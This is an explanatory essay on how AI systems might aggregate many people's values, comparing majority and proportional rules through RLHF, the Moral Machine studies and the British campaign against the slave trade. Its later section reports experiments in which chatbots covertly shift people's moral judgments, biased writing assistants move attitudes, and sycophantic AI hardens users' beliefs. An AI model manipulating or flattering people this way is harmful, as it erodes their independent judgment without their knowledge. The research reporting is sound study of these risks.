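# Proportional versus majority aggregation of values for AI

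## Majority rule and proportional influence when an AI learns values from many people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions or acts for people has to treat some outcomes as better than others. Its developers can write down these values or have the system learn them from people's judgments. Many people will disagree, so some rule has to turn their judgments into one way of behaving. A majority rule lets the view with the most support decide the whole outcome, while a proportional rule gives each view influence that matches its share of support. This share is the fraction of people who hold the view or, for one person torn between several moral views, that person's credence (degree of belief) in it.

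*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) illustrates the difference with a fixed bloc of 51% of voters who agree on every question. If the most popular option always wins, the bloc gets its way in every decision and the other 49% have no influence. A proportional rule would instead let a group of α% of the voters control about α% of the decisions. For example, if a fifth of the staff in a university department work on one topic and vote for candidates in it, at least one hire every five years should go to that topic.

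Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments only makes the moral decision less visible, though some developers treat it as a way to have AI reflect what people want without anyone settling what is right. Somebody still chooses whose judgments count, how to collect them, and which rule combines them.

### Why draw values from many people

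An AI could instead learn its values from one person or a small team. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values), uses the term "human safety problems" for what can go wrong with this. The idea comes from machine learning, where an image classifier that does well on pictures like those in its training data may fail on unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can often construct an input that it misclassifies. Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. They make sense in the range of situations where people acquired them, but outside that range they may lead to judgments that are close to random.

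In Dai's examples of distorted preferences, a person may want the wrong things, for instance by giving too much weight to the ideology or religion of the day and too little to other serious moral concerns. A person may also have bad preferences about how their own values should change. They may take no interest in arguments against their beliefs, punish people who disagree, or admire moral certainty over doubt. Powerful people often pick advisers who tell them they are right. Some mistakes come from inexperience with dangerous new choices, such as which changes to one's own mind are safe, or how to treat a message that an AI has optimised to persuade.

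A well-meaning AI could make all this worse. It could give its user power faster than the user's moral judgment can develop, or search for what the user likes best and find something more like an addiction. Other people's AIs may also corrupt the user on purpose. Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has adopted a view but hard to distinguish honest argument from manipulation.

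Other alignment researchers think the analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice that a situation is strange, and human reasoning has coped with environments very different from the one it evolved in. Dai accepts that gut feeling and explicit reasoning can check each other, but both can fail in the same direction, and an extremely persuasive argument can still be wrong. The disagreement seems to be about how often this happens, since hardly anyone denies that it can.

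Pooling many people's values reduces the harm done when flattery has distorted one person's judgment. If that person alone sets an AI's values, nothing offsets the distortion. As one of a hundred people, they have a hundredth of the influence under a proportional rule and none under a majority rule unless the vote is nearly tied.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses another reason to pool people's values. Reasonable people disagree about morality and nobody can prove who is right, so a developer cannot defend an AI's values by showing that they are correct. Advocates of democratic methods hope to justify the values politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

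They may also hope that a majority is more likely to be right than a single person. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which this is true. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, each has a 60% chance of getting it right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the conditions of independence and competence, and that the theorem also assumes there is a fact about what is right, which is itself in doubt.

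Independence between people's errors matters most when their values are corrupted. Pooling dilutes an error that one person makes alone, but not one that most people share, and moral errors are often shared. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad suggest, based on humanity's moral track record, that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that undermines them. If so, the whole population shares the distortion, and a larger sample will not remove it.

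Pooling people's values dilutes the influence of reformers as much as that of corrupted participants. Reformers are a minority who are right about a moral wrong that most others overlook, as the early British opponents of the slave trade were. Corrupted participants are people whose values have been distorted, for example by power, flattery or manipulation. One reformer among a hundred people gets a hundredth of the influence, the same as one corrupted participant would.

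*Wei Dai's Shortform* gives a reason to care about this loss in particular. According to Dai, most people don't want to work out what is right by careful reasoning and are playing status games instead. The priority for now should therefore be to preserve the ability to do the best thing later, once somebody has found out what it is. A rule that eliminates minority views early reduces that ability.

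### What standard training does with disagreement

The main way of giving language models their values is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Developers start with a model that can already write. They show annotators, usually paid, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a single score. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

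When each response gets only one score, that score has to combine the judgments of annotators who disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that, when they conflict, some of them have misperceived a truth they all share. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that developers often ignore whether the annotators represent anybody.

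A small calculation with the formulas that Halpern and colleagues set out shows what can happen to a minority. Say that 60 annotators prefer response *a* and 40 prefer response *b*. The standard reward model takes the probability that an annotator prefers *a* to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the score. A 60% preference therefore gives a score gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41. If training then reaches its ideal optimum, it multiplies the model's original odds of *a* over *b* by e^(β × 0.41), which is 1.5^β. The number β says how hard training pushes towards high scores. Starting from even odds, β = 1 yields *a* 60% of the time, which happens to be exactly proportional. With β = 10 the model gives *a* more than 98% of the time. The annotators and their answers are the same in both cases, and a training setting has turned a 60% majority into near-total control.

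Many developers go further and replace each set of conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, so a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split look identical in the data. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A response that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner, and this kind of training ranks it first. There may be no such response, since one majority can prefer *a* to *b*, another *b* to *c*, and a third *c* to *a*.

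Without the majority labels, idealised RLHF ranks each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative (the Borda rule in voting theory). This is not strictly majority rule, because a compromise that few people mind can beat the favourite of a narrow majority. I don't expect reformers to gain much from this, because the rule ranks divisive responses lower, and reformers' answers are usually divisive. According to *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), training towards one target generally marginalises minority perspectives and severely reduces the variety of what models produce.

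An average that gives everyone equal weight can still be a majority rule. Suppose an AI ranks options by a score, 60 people want a certain feature to count +1, and 40 want it to count −1. The average, +0.2, is a weak preference, but it ranks every pair of options as the 60 would and never as the 40 would. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, prove that averaging can fail this badly for any minority whose preferences are the reverse of the majority's. Their standard for a proportional ranking is that a group with share α of the population should agree with the ranking on at least a fraction α of all pairs.

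### Five ways to pay out a share

Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 hold view A, 36 hold view B and 4 hold view C. If everyone ranks their own view first, A beats each rival by at least 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner. Under majority rule, A determines the whole outcome, and B has no more influence than C despite having nine times the support.

Under a proportional rule C is due 4%, but 4% of what? Proposals differ a good deal on this.

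Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a lottery in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. They designed it for an imagined parliament of moral theories inside one person's head. Under this rule, C has a 4% chance of deciding each vote outright. Over 100 independent votes it should win about four, with a nearly 2% chance of winning none. One of its wins could fall on the most important vote.

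If influence is measured in turns, C decides 4 rounds in 100, and luck plays no part. However, the guarantees that Chandak and colleagues study round down to whole turns, so C has no guaranteed turn in a series of fewer than 25 decisions, even if its members agree in every round.

If group C makes up 4% of the population, a language model that answers the same question for many users can give C's answer 4 times in 100. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a formal version of this from related work, which requires a model to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to its weight in the population. C's answer still appears some of the time, but a user who asks once gets only one answer, chosen by chance.

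**A portion of resources.** *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses donors who split their money among charities according to their credence in the moral theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way. Under such a split, C would get $4 of every $100 and could spend it while A and B spend theirs. This works for money, land or computing time, but not for a question like whether to permit a practice at all.

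C's 4% share could serve as its weight in bargaining. C would send 4 of 100 delegates to a negotiation, where they could trade, for instance by supporting A on many small matters in return for help on the one C cares about most. C's final influence may be well above 4% on that matter and near zero elsewhere. How much it gets depends on what the others want from it and what each side can expect if the talks fail.

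Guaranteed turns and the lottery can have very different effects. In a single irreversible decision, guaranteed turns give C no influence, while the lottery gives it a 4% chance of deciding the outcome for everyone.

### The same four people, described twice

Suppose first that the four people in C are reformers who rightly object to a serious harm that the other 96 have never thought about. Any influence they have is a gain, and the gain may be much larger than their 4% share, because the others can see what acting on C's view looks like and perhaps change their minds.

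Now suppose the four are corrupted participants. Each has spent a year with an AI companion that agreed with everything they said, and has come to believe that people outside their own circle deserve no consideration. They are as sincere and as sure of themselves as the reformers, and their ballots look the same. A rule whose only inputs are the numbers 60, 36 and 4 must secure the same result for C whether the four are reformers or corrupted participants.

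Majority rule gives C no influence, whether its four members are reformers or have been corrupted. Its protection against corruption ends abruptly, because if manipulation spreads until 51 people hold the corrupted view, they decide the whole outcome. A proportional rule would limit them to 51% of it. Reformers face the same threshold under majority rule, and may have to win over nearly half the population before anything changes. Under a proportional rule, reformers gain influence with each person they persuade, but manipulators gain just as much with each person they capture.

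The harm C causes also need not be proportional to its four per cent of the influence. Much depends on whether C's members want to be left alone or want to hurt others. Critics have raised the second possibility as a danger of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Screening out the corrupted participants before counting would require someone to judge which values are corrupt, and a majority that overlooks a moral wrong is likely to think the people who complain about it have distorted values. A proportional rule should therefore keep the insights of a few moral reformers without also keeping the influence of a few people with corrupted values, which is a hard test to pass.

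## British abolition: how a minority moral view gained ground

Almost everyone now agrees that the people who campaigned against the British slave trade in the 1780s were right. They needed twenty years to end the trade and about fifty to end slavery in the British colonies. Their campaign suggests some of what reformers need from a rule that combines people's values.

### From twelve men to two Acts

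Twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London on 22 May 1787. Some members wanted to free every enslaved person, but as Understanding Slavery's *The Campaign for Abolition* explains, the society asked only for an end to the trade. This goal looked more manageable because most slave ships left from British ports and Parliament could regulate shipping.

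Few people could vote, but according to *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020), all British subjects had the right to petition the House of Commons. Thomas Clarkson, the society's travelling organiser, toured the country to encourage petitions. Campaigners gathered more than 100,000 signatures in 1788, which helped start a parliamentary debate (UK Parliament, *The history of petitions*). The planters, merchants and shipowners who made their living from the slave trade also petitioned.

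In 1791 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88, which *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* (It Wisnae Us) calls a resounding defeat. The next year Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, 185 of them from Scotland by the National Library of Scotland's count. *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) puts the number of signatures at 400,000. That was about 4% of Great Britain's roughly ten million people, though many others may have agreed. The Commons then voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords postponed the matter.

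The campaign stalled for more than a decade. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, popular support could even hurt it, because working people in the manufacturing towns were becoming politically active, which frightened the government. Parliament banned the trade in an Act of 25 March 1807.

Many abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the slave trade ended, but it didn't. In 1823 campaigners founded a society to work for gradual abolition. Hansard's *Colonial Slavery* records that in November 1830 the politician Henry Brougham presented 355 petitions against colonial slavery at once, 283 of them from Yorkshire. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, but many freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

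Enslaved people in the colonies had no vote on abolition. Formerly enslaved men in London, including Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, campaigned and wrote to the movement's leaders. But a proportional rule applied to British opinion would still have given slave traders their share of influence while giving none to the people they traded.

### Many people disapproved and few acted

The British case only partly fits the earlier definition of reformers as people who see a wrong that most others overlook. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown accepts his interviewer's premise that antislavery sentiment was already widespread by the 1780s. He thinks it takes little insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong. During the American Revolution, Britons and Americans blamed each other for slavery, which would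 have made no sense if they had seen nothing wrong with it, but most of them then did nothing about it.

Brown compares this with eating meat today. He thinks many people know it is cruel and carry on because everyone else does. The abolitionists were unusual in that they organised.

The Quakers had no fixed theology and no hierarchy that could silence dissenters, so when some members began to argue that a Quaker should not own slaves, the argument could spread. Withdrawing from slavery became a test of being a good Quaker, and they took the cause to the outside world only later. Brown also thinks that nearly all abolitionists had other motives that mattered to them at least as much as ending slavery. Clarkson, for example, was in his early twenties and wanted to make his name.

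Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* describes how campaigners organised in one town, Plymouth. Clarkson visited in November 1788 and encouraged a local committee, which produced the first version of the famous diagram of the slave ship Brookes, with captives packed between its decks. Later petitions began when local men signed a request for the mayor to call a public meeting. Lawyers provided nearly a quarter of the signatures on the largest such request, in 1826. One organiser advised a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first, to draft the resolutions and decide what part each person would take.

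If Brown is right, the result of a poll in 1785 would have depended heavily on the question. A majority might have said that slavery was wrong, but far fewer might have agreed that Britain should give up the trade and its profits. An AI trained on both sets of answers could have condemned slavery in general and still helped a merchant fit out a slave ship.

### Three tests for a rule

A proportional rule can give a minority view influence only if the sample includes someone who holds it. Suppose a developer draws 20 annotators at random from a population in which 4% hold view C. The chance that none of them holds it is 0.96^20, or about 44%. With 100 annotators, it falls to under 2%. Even when the sample includes view C, replacing each disagreement with the majority's answer removes it.

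Reformers also need to be able to act on the issue they care about most. The abolitionists concentrated on the British slave trade, which a single parliament could ban. If a rule had given them 4% of all public decisions, chosen without regard to what they wanted, they might have used their influence on turnpikes and harbour dues instead.

The 1791 vote shows how much a minority's chances depend on the voting rule. The abolitionists lost with 35% of the votes cast. If each option's chance of winning had equalled its share of the votes, they would have had a 35% chance of winning that day, and about an 88% chance of winning at least once in five such votes. But their opponents could have called for a repeal under the same rule, with a 65% chance of success each time.

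Finally, the view's share of support has to be able to grow, and the aggregation rule has to respond when it does. Signatures on abolition petitions roughly quadrupled between 1788 and 1792. This growth was far from certain. Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or pressure. 80,000 Hours summarises part of his case: if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared in history, but only one lasting movement did. If a rule blocks a movement this rare, another may not appear.

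### Argument or contest between groups

The growth test assumes that reformers can win people over. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) gives a reason to doubt that argument wins over many of them. In her study of American abolitionism, appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule mostly failed to shift people whose racism and position of power biased their moral views. Slavery's defenders could accept the principle and deny that it applied.

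On this view, moral change depends more on people who contest a wrong they suffer and make it hard or impossible to ignore. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) supports this view. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery, and Anderson argues that freed people's challenges to the terms of their work were critical in shaping what others understood freedom to mean. She thinks such experiments correct moral bias better when everyone affected can take part.

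One reply is that the American evidence comes from a single country, and abolition went differently elsewhere. In Britain, most of the petitioners had never been enslaved and had little to gain. Another is that animals, young children and future generations cannot organise mass resistance, yet laws now protect them to some extent, so concern for a group must sometimes spread without pressure from that group. A third is that true views have at least a slight advantage in an argument, whereas in a contest the advantage goes to whoever is stronger.

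The British case doesn't settle the matter. Huzzey says a study of one town can't determine how much economic interests, slave resistance and moral concern each swayed members of Parliament. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had freed themselves by 1804, three years before the British Act. Brown's own account also gives conflict a role, since he thinks the split between Britain and its American colonies turned private unease about slavery into a political issue.

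If Anderson is right, giving reformers their share of influence will do less than their supporters hope unless the people who suffer the wrong also have a share. Replies to Anderson suggest that a small group speaking on behalf of others may achieve more than Anderson's argument implies.

### Shares fixed once and shares measured again

A developer could measure people's views once and build the resulting shares into an AI permanently, or measure them again every few years. In the earlier example of 100 people, 60 hold view A, 36 hold B and 4 hold C. Suppose C's support doubles each decade, and A and B lose supporters in proportion to their size.

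| Decade | C's support | C's influence: proportional, fixed at the start | C's influence: proportional, measured again | C's influence: majority, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| 4 | 64% | 4% | 64% | 100% |

With fixed shares, C still has 4% of the influence when nearly two thirds of people agree with it. If people's views are measured again, majority rule eventually gives C more influence than that, but only after four decades in which C has none.

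Measuring public values again can also hurt reformers. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, writes that periods of decay between petition drives temporarily destroyed the cause. A new count during one of those periods could have taken away influence the abolitionists had already won. A fixed share of influence, or a guaranteed minimum, would have let them keep some until support recovered.

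The larger worry about fixed shares is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives dwindle. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary training makes lock-in more likely because methods such as RLHF learn from present-day preferences, including moral mistakes that hardly anyone has noticed yet. The AI then reinforces these values in its users.

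Their answer was to train AI on how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English, and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model represented the people of its century. They gave each model a questionnaire of 5,104 items and converted its answers into scores on 19 dimensions of value.

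Qiu and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, an AI had to keep up with values as they changed over the centuries. In the second, it had to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the AI learned from the stand-in humans, who were then trained on its output, and the score measured how far those stand-ins moved towards the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining on each century's preferences with extending the trend into the future. The better of their two forecasting methods continued the latest change in a straight line. With RLHF, it scored 29.5 points at anticipating later values, against 23.3 for retraining. With another training method, direct preference optimisation, retraining scored higher, by 31.7 to 30.1. On the two-way task, forecasting did better than retraining with direct preference optimisation but broke the model with RLHF. They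 call the results exploratory and say that their stand-in humans had limited ability to reflect real historical trends.

The scoring also counts movement towards later values as progress, so if people's values had become corrupted over a century, an AI that predicted this would have scored well. A straight-line forecast has the same weakness, because when a view has gone from 4% to 8%, the next forecast is 12%, regardless of what the view is or how it spread.

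### Corrupted values can spread the same way

Clarkson travelled more than 35,000 miles to win support for abolition. A chatbot can argue with millions of people at once, and recent experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's moral judgments.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among participants who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where the chatbot argued for strictness,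 the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for acts that people had discussed only in neutral terms.

The sample was small. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. The technique worked for both strictness and leniency, so presumably reformers and manipulators could both use it.

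AI may shift people's views even without a conversation. Two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people tested a writing assistant that offered biased suggestions as they wrote about social issues. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias, before or afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

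AI can also stop views from changing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who tells a chatbot a belief and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree, picks examples that fit the belief instead of a fair sample. Even a perfectly rational user who assumes the sample is fair will grow more confident with each example and get no closer to the truth. If everybody had such a chatbot, reformers would struggle to persuade anyone, and their share could stay at 4% however often somebody measured it.

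The share of people who hold a value can also change without persuasion. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which some people cooperate if they expect others to, and can use a moral AI that commits them to cooperating. This makes cooperation credible but gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of cooperative people shrinks over time. Letting people refuse to deal with each other sometimes prevents this.

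The effects on individuals could build up if developers keep training new models on the opinions that earlier ones have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of users who each estimate an unknown quantity and consult the same AI, which learns from all of them. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it, so everyone counts the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each user and λ₂ how far each user trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as oneself. With *n* users, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

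*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

For 100 users, it is enough for both levels of trust to be above 0.1. However, people may trust an AI less as the group behind it grows, though independent fact-checking counteracts this.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people. Each held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and consulted an authority that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion, although on one topic it had started out evenly balanced. The authority gave everyone a single summary. A summary that reported each view in proportion to its support might have preserved more of the disagreement, but the simulation didn't include one.

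Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is weaker. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in messages that about 167,000 people sent to versions of ChatGPT over a year. Variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version came in. Over the whole period, though, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers say they don't yet know why the drops happened.

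If a developer counts opinions again after people have used an AI, the results will partly reflect the AI's own influence. The developer could avoid this by using only opinions from before the AI's release, but would miss later changes in opinion. A count from early 1787, for example, would have included only the support that British abolitionists had before their campaign began.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their minds through a process of learning, such as one that reduced their biases, there is some reason to think the new view is better, without assuming so in advance. Plymouth's abolitionists argued their case at public meetings, while the people in Teng and colleagues' experiment didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them. The totals used by majority and proportional rules don't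 show this difference, so a developer who wanted to use it would also have to record how people came to their views.

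## Driverless-car dilemmas: averaging people's judgments or giving each group its turns

Researchers have tried both averaging and turn-taking on a large set of moral judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The characters come in 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a female doctor and a dog. Each visitor judges 13 dilemmas in a session.

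According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the site, said it was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. He and several colleagues then proposed using the answers to automate decisions.

### One set of weights for everybody

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many characters of each type it involved. For each person, they fitted a weight to each number so that the outcomes the person tended to choose got higher weighted totals, then they averaged everyone's weights. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the average weights and take the highest-scoring one, because it would not have time to evaluate 1.3 million separate models. They meant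 this method only for cases that neither engineering nor the law could settle.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the average by comparing its choices with those of a Borda count among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The researchers call this accuracy, but with two options a Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2% figure means that the average nearly always matches the majority's choice.

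The individual models were also rough. In a simulation, models fitted to 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and the Moral Machine has only about 14 choices per person. Noothigattu and colleagues expected averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers, but it would also largely cancel out a reformer's unusual weights.

### What a minority gets from the average

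In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how this averaging affects a minority. They assumed that the population splits into two groups, that members of the same group have identical weights, and that the minority's share of the population, α, is below one half. They then asked how often the minority gets its way in contested cases, where the two groups prefer different outcomes.

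Averaging weights each group's scores by the group's size and ranks outcomes by the total. When the groups disagree about which of two outcomes is better, a 40% minority therefore gets its way only if its scores for them differ by more than 1.5 times as much as the majority's do. For a 4% minority, the difference must be more than 24 times the majority's.

How often this happens depends on how far apart the groups are. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle φ between the arrows measures their disagreement. If outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a fraction φ/180° of all pairs. The average arrow lies between the two, at an angle δ from the majority's, where

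tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ),

and the minority wins a fraction δ/φ of contested cases. These formulas give the following results when everyone is truthful.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they dispute | Contested cases won by a 40% minority | Contested cases won by a 4% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 3.4% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 1.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 0.8% |
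| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when it disagrees most with the majority. The bottom row matches the earlier case in which 60 people want a feature and 40 oppose it.

Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority. Suppose the majority's true weights are (1, 0) and a 40% minority, which cares about something the majority ignores, reports (0, 1). If the majority falsely reports (0.745, −0.667), the average is (0.447, 0). This has the same direction as the majority's true weights, and only direction affects the ranking, so the majority wins every contested case. Feffer and colleagues prove that the same happens at every pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group can gain by changing its own. For a 40% minority, such an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than about 138° apart.

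This part of the analysis is less like the real website, where visitors choose between pictures and never see the average. People would need to know the average's direction and each group's size to exploit it. The figures that assume truthful answers don't depend on people knowing this.

Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for averaging. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every contested case even when everybody is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person is proportional and also gives nobody a reason to lie. Economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's views.

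Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, a single fixed set of weights that minimises the average squared angle to people's arrows. With two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, where α is the minority's share of people, so a 4% minority wins 4% of contested cases. With more groups, they prove only that each group agrees with the ranking on at least its share of all pairs, including undisputed ones. This guarantee is weak for a small group. Two groups whose arrows are 90° apart already agree on half of all pairs, so a 4% group would get far more than its guaranteed 4% even if the majority decided everything.

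### Phragmén's rule

Chandak and colleagues keep the separate models and let them vote on each decision as it comes up, with each model approving one or more of the options. They choose the winners using a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament and that other researchers had already adapted to repeated decisions.

Every voter starts with a load of zero. Each decision carries a load of 1, which the supporters of the winning option must share. Before a round is decided, the rule calculates for each option how high its supporters' loads would rise if they shared the new load as evenly as possible. Supporters whose load is already above that level take on nothing. The level for an option *c* is

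s(c) = the minimum, over all groups S of its supporters, of (1 + total load of S) / (number of people in S).

The option with the lowest level wins, and the supporters who share its load move up to that level. People who have won little so far have low loads, so their options gradually become more likely to win.

In the earlier example, 60 people hold view A, 36 hold B and 4 hold C, and we assume here that each group approves only its own option in every round. To keep the numbers whole, we give each decision a load of 180 instead of 1, which doesn't affect who wins. A win then adds 3 to the load of each A supporter, 5 to each B supporter and 45 to each C supporter.

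| Round | Level if A wins | Level if B wins | Level if C wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 45 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 45 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 45 | A |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 45 | A |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 45 | B |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 45 | A |

After 22 rounds, A has won 14 times and B 8 times. All three options now stand at 45, so each wins one of the next three rounds, in an order that depends on the tie-breaking rule. After 25 rounds, A has won 15 times, B 9 times and C once. Everyone's load is then equal, and the cycle starts again.

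The rule also guarantees what Chandak and colleagues call proportional justified representation. For example, Peters explains in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* that if in each round there is an option that the same 30% of voters all approve, the decision will satisfy this group in at least 30% of rounds.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 100 voters and 10 rounds, and a cohesive group of 30 is satisfied only twice. Its members would then carry a total load of at most 2, so the option they agree on would never need a level above 3/30, or 0.1, and nothing with a higher level could beat it. In the rounds the group lost, the other 70 voters could therefore have taken on a load of at most 70 × 0.1 = 7. But the group lost 8 rounds, each with a load of 1, so those voters must have taken on a load of 8, which is a contradiction.

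The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a round counts as satisfying the group if a single member approves the decision, and it can be a different member each time. A group that agrees in only half the rounds is guaranteed half as much, so such a group with 30% of the voters would be guaranteed 15% of the rounds.

### The test on the Moral Machine data

Thirteen answers are too few to model a person well, so Chandak and colleagues fitted one model for each of 197 countries and gave each country one vote. They generated 100 rounds with 100 options each, and each country approved its favourite in each round. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country.

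This combined model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds, rather than merging the countries' views roughly in proportion. Phragmén's rule and four other rules that aim at proportionality matched the simple vote less often. They spread satisfaction much more equally between countries, and countries at the 25th percentile of satisfaction were more satisfied.

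Chandak and colleagues had deliberately generated options that countries disagreed about, because countries' preferences over random options tend to be very similar. Baharav and colleagues found the same similarity in 137 models learned from Moral Machine data. The average angle between two models was 21°, so they would disagree on only about 12% of pairs. The ordinary average and the angular mean were almost identical. The choice of rule mattered once they kept only the two features that divided people most. The ordinary average then gave the worst-treated voter 0.4 times the agreement it was due, while the angular mean gave 1.9 times.

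Using countries as voters also hides minorities within each country. If 4% of people in every country held view C, probably no country's model would vote for it, and even a rule that is perfectly proportional between countries would then give C nothing.

### What one decision in 25 is worth

If C's members do have their own votes, the value of their one turn in 25 depends on what they want.

Suppose group C's members are reformers who believe that a car must never choose whom to kill by occupation. Under turn-taking, the car ignores occupations in one dilemma out of 25 and may still weigh an executive against a doctor in the other 24. A ban on discrimination makes little sense if the car obeys it only 4% of the time. Whether a victim's job counts would also depend on how many dilemmas the system had already decided, so turn-taking can give opposite answers to the same dilemma. Noothigattu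 and colleagues wanted to avoid glaring inconsistency, and they required that removing a losing option should never change the winner.

A fixed set of weights treats identical cases alike, but it doesn't satisfy this principle. The reformers want occupation to have zero weight, and the angular mean would only reduce its weight a little in every case.

Other moral demands can be met in part. If Britain had cancelled one slave voyage in 25, the people those ships would have carried as captives would have been spared, although the trade would have continued. Reformers who want to reduce a harm get about 4% of what they ask for.

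Suppose that C's members are corrupted and think people outside their circle deserve no consideration. When their turn comes, the car may kill five strangers to save one of their friends. Those deaths are just as bad even if the car would have chosen differently in the other 24 dilemmas. So when a principle has to hold every time, turn-taking gives reformers almost nothing, but it still lets corrupted participants do about a twenty-fifth of the damage they would do with full control.

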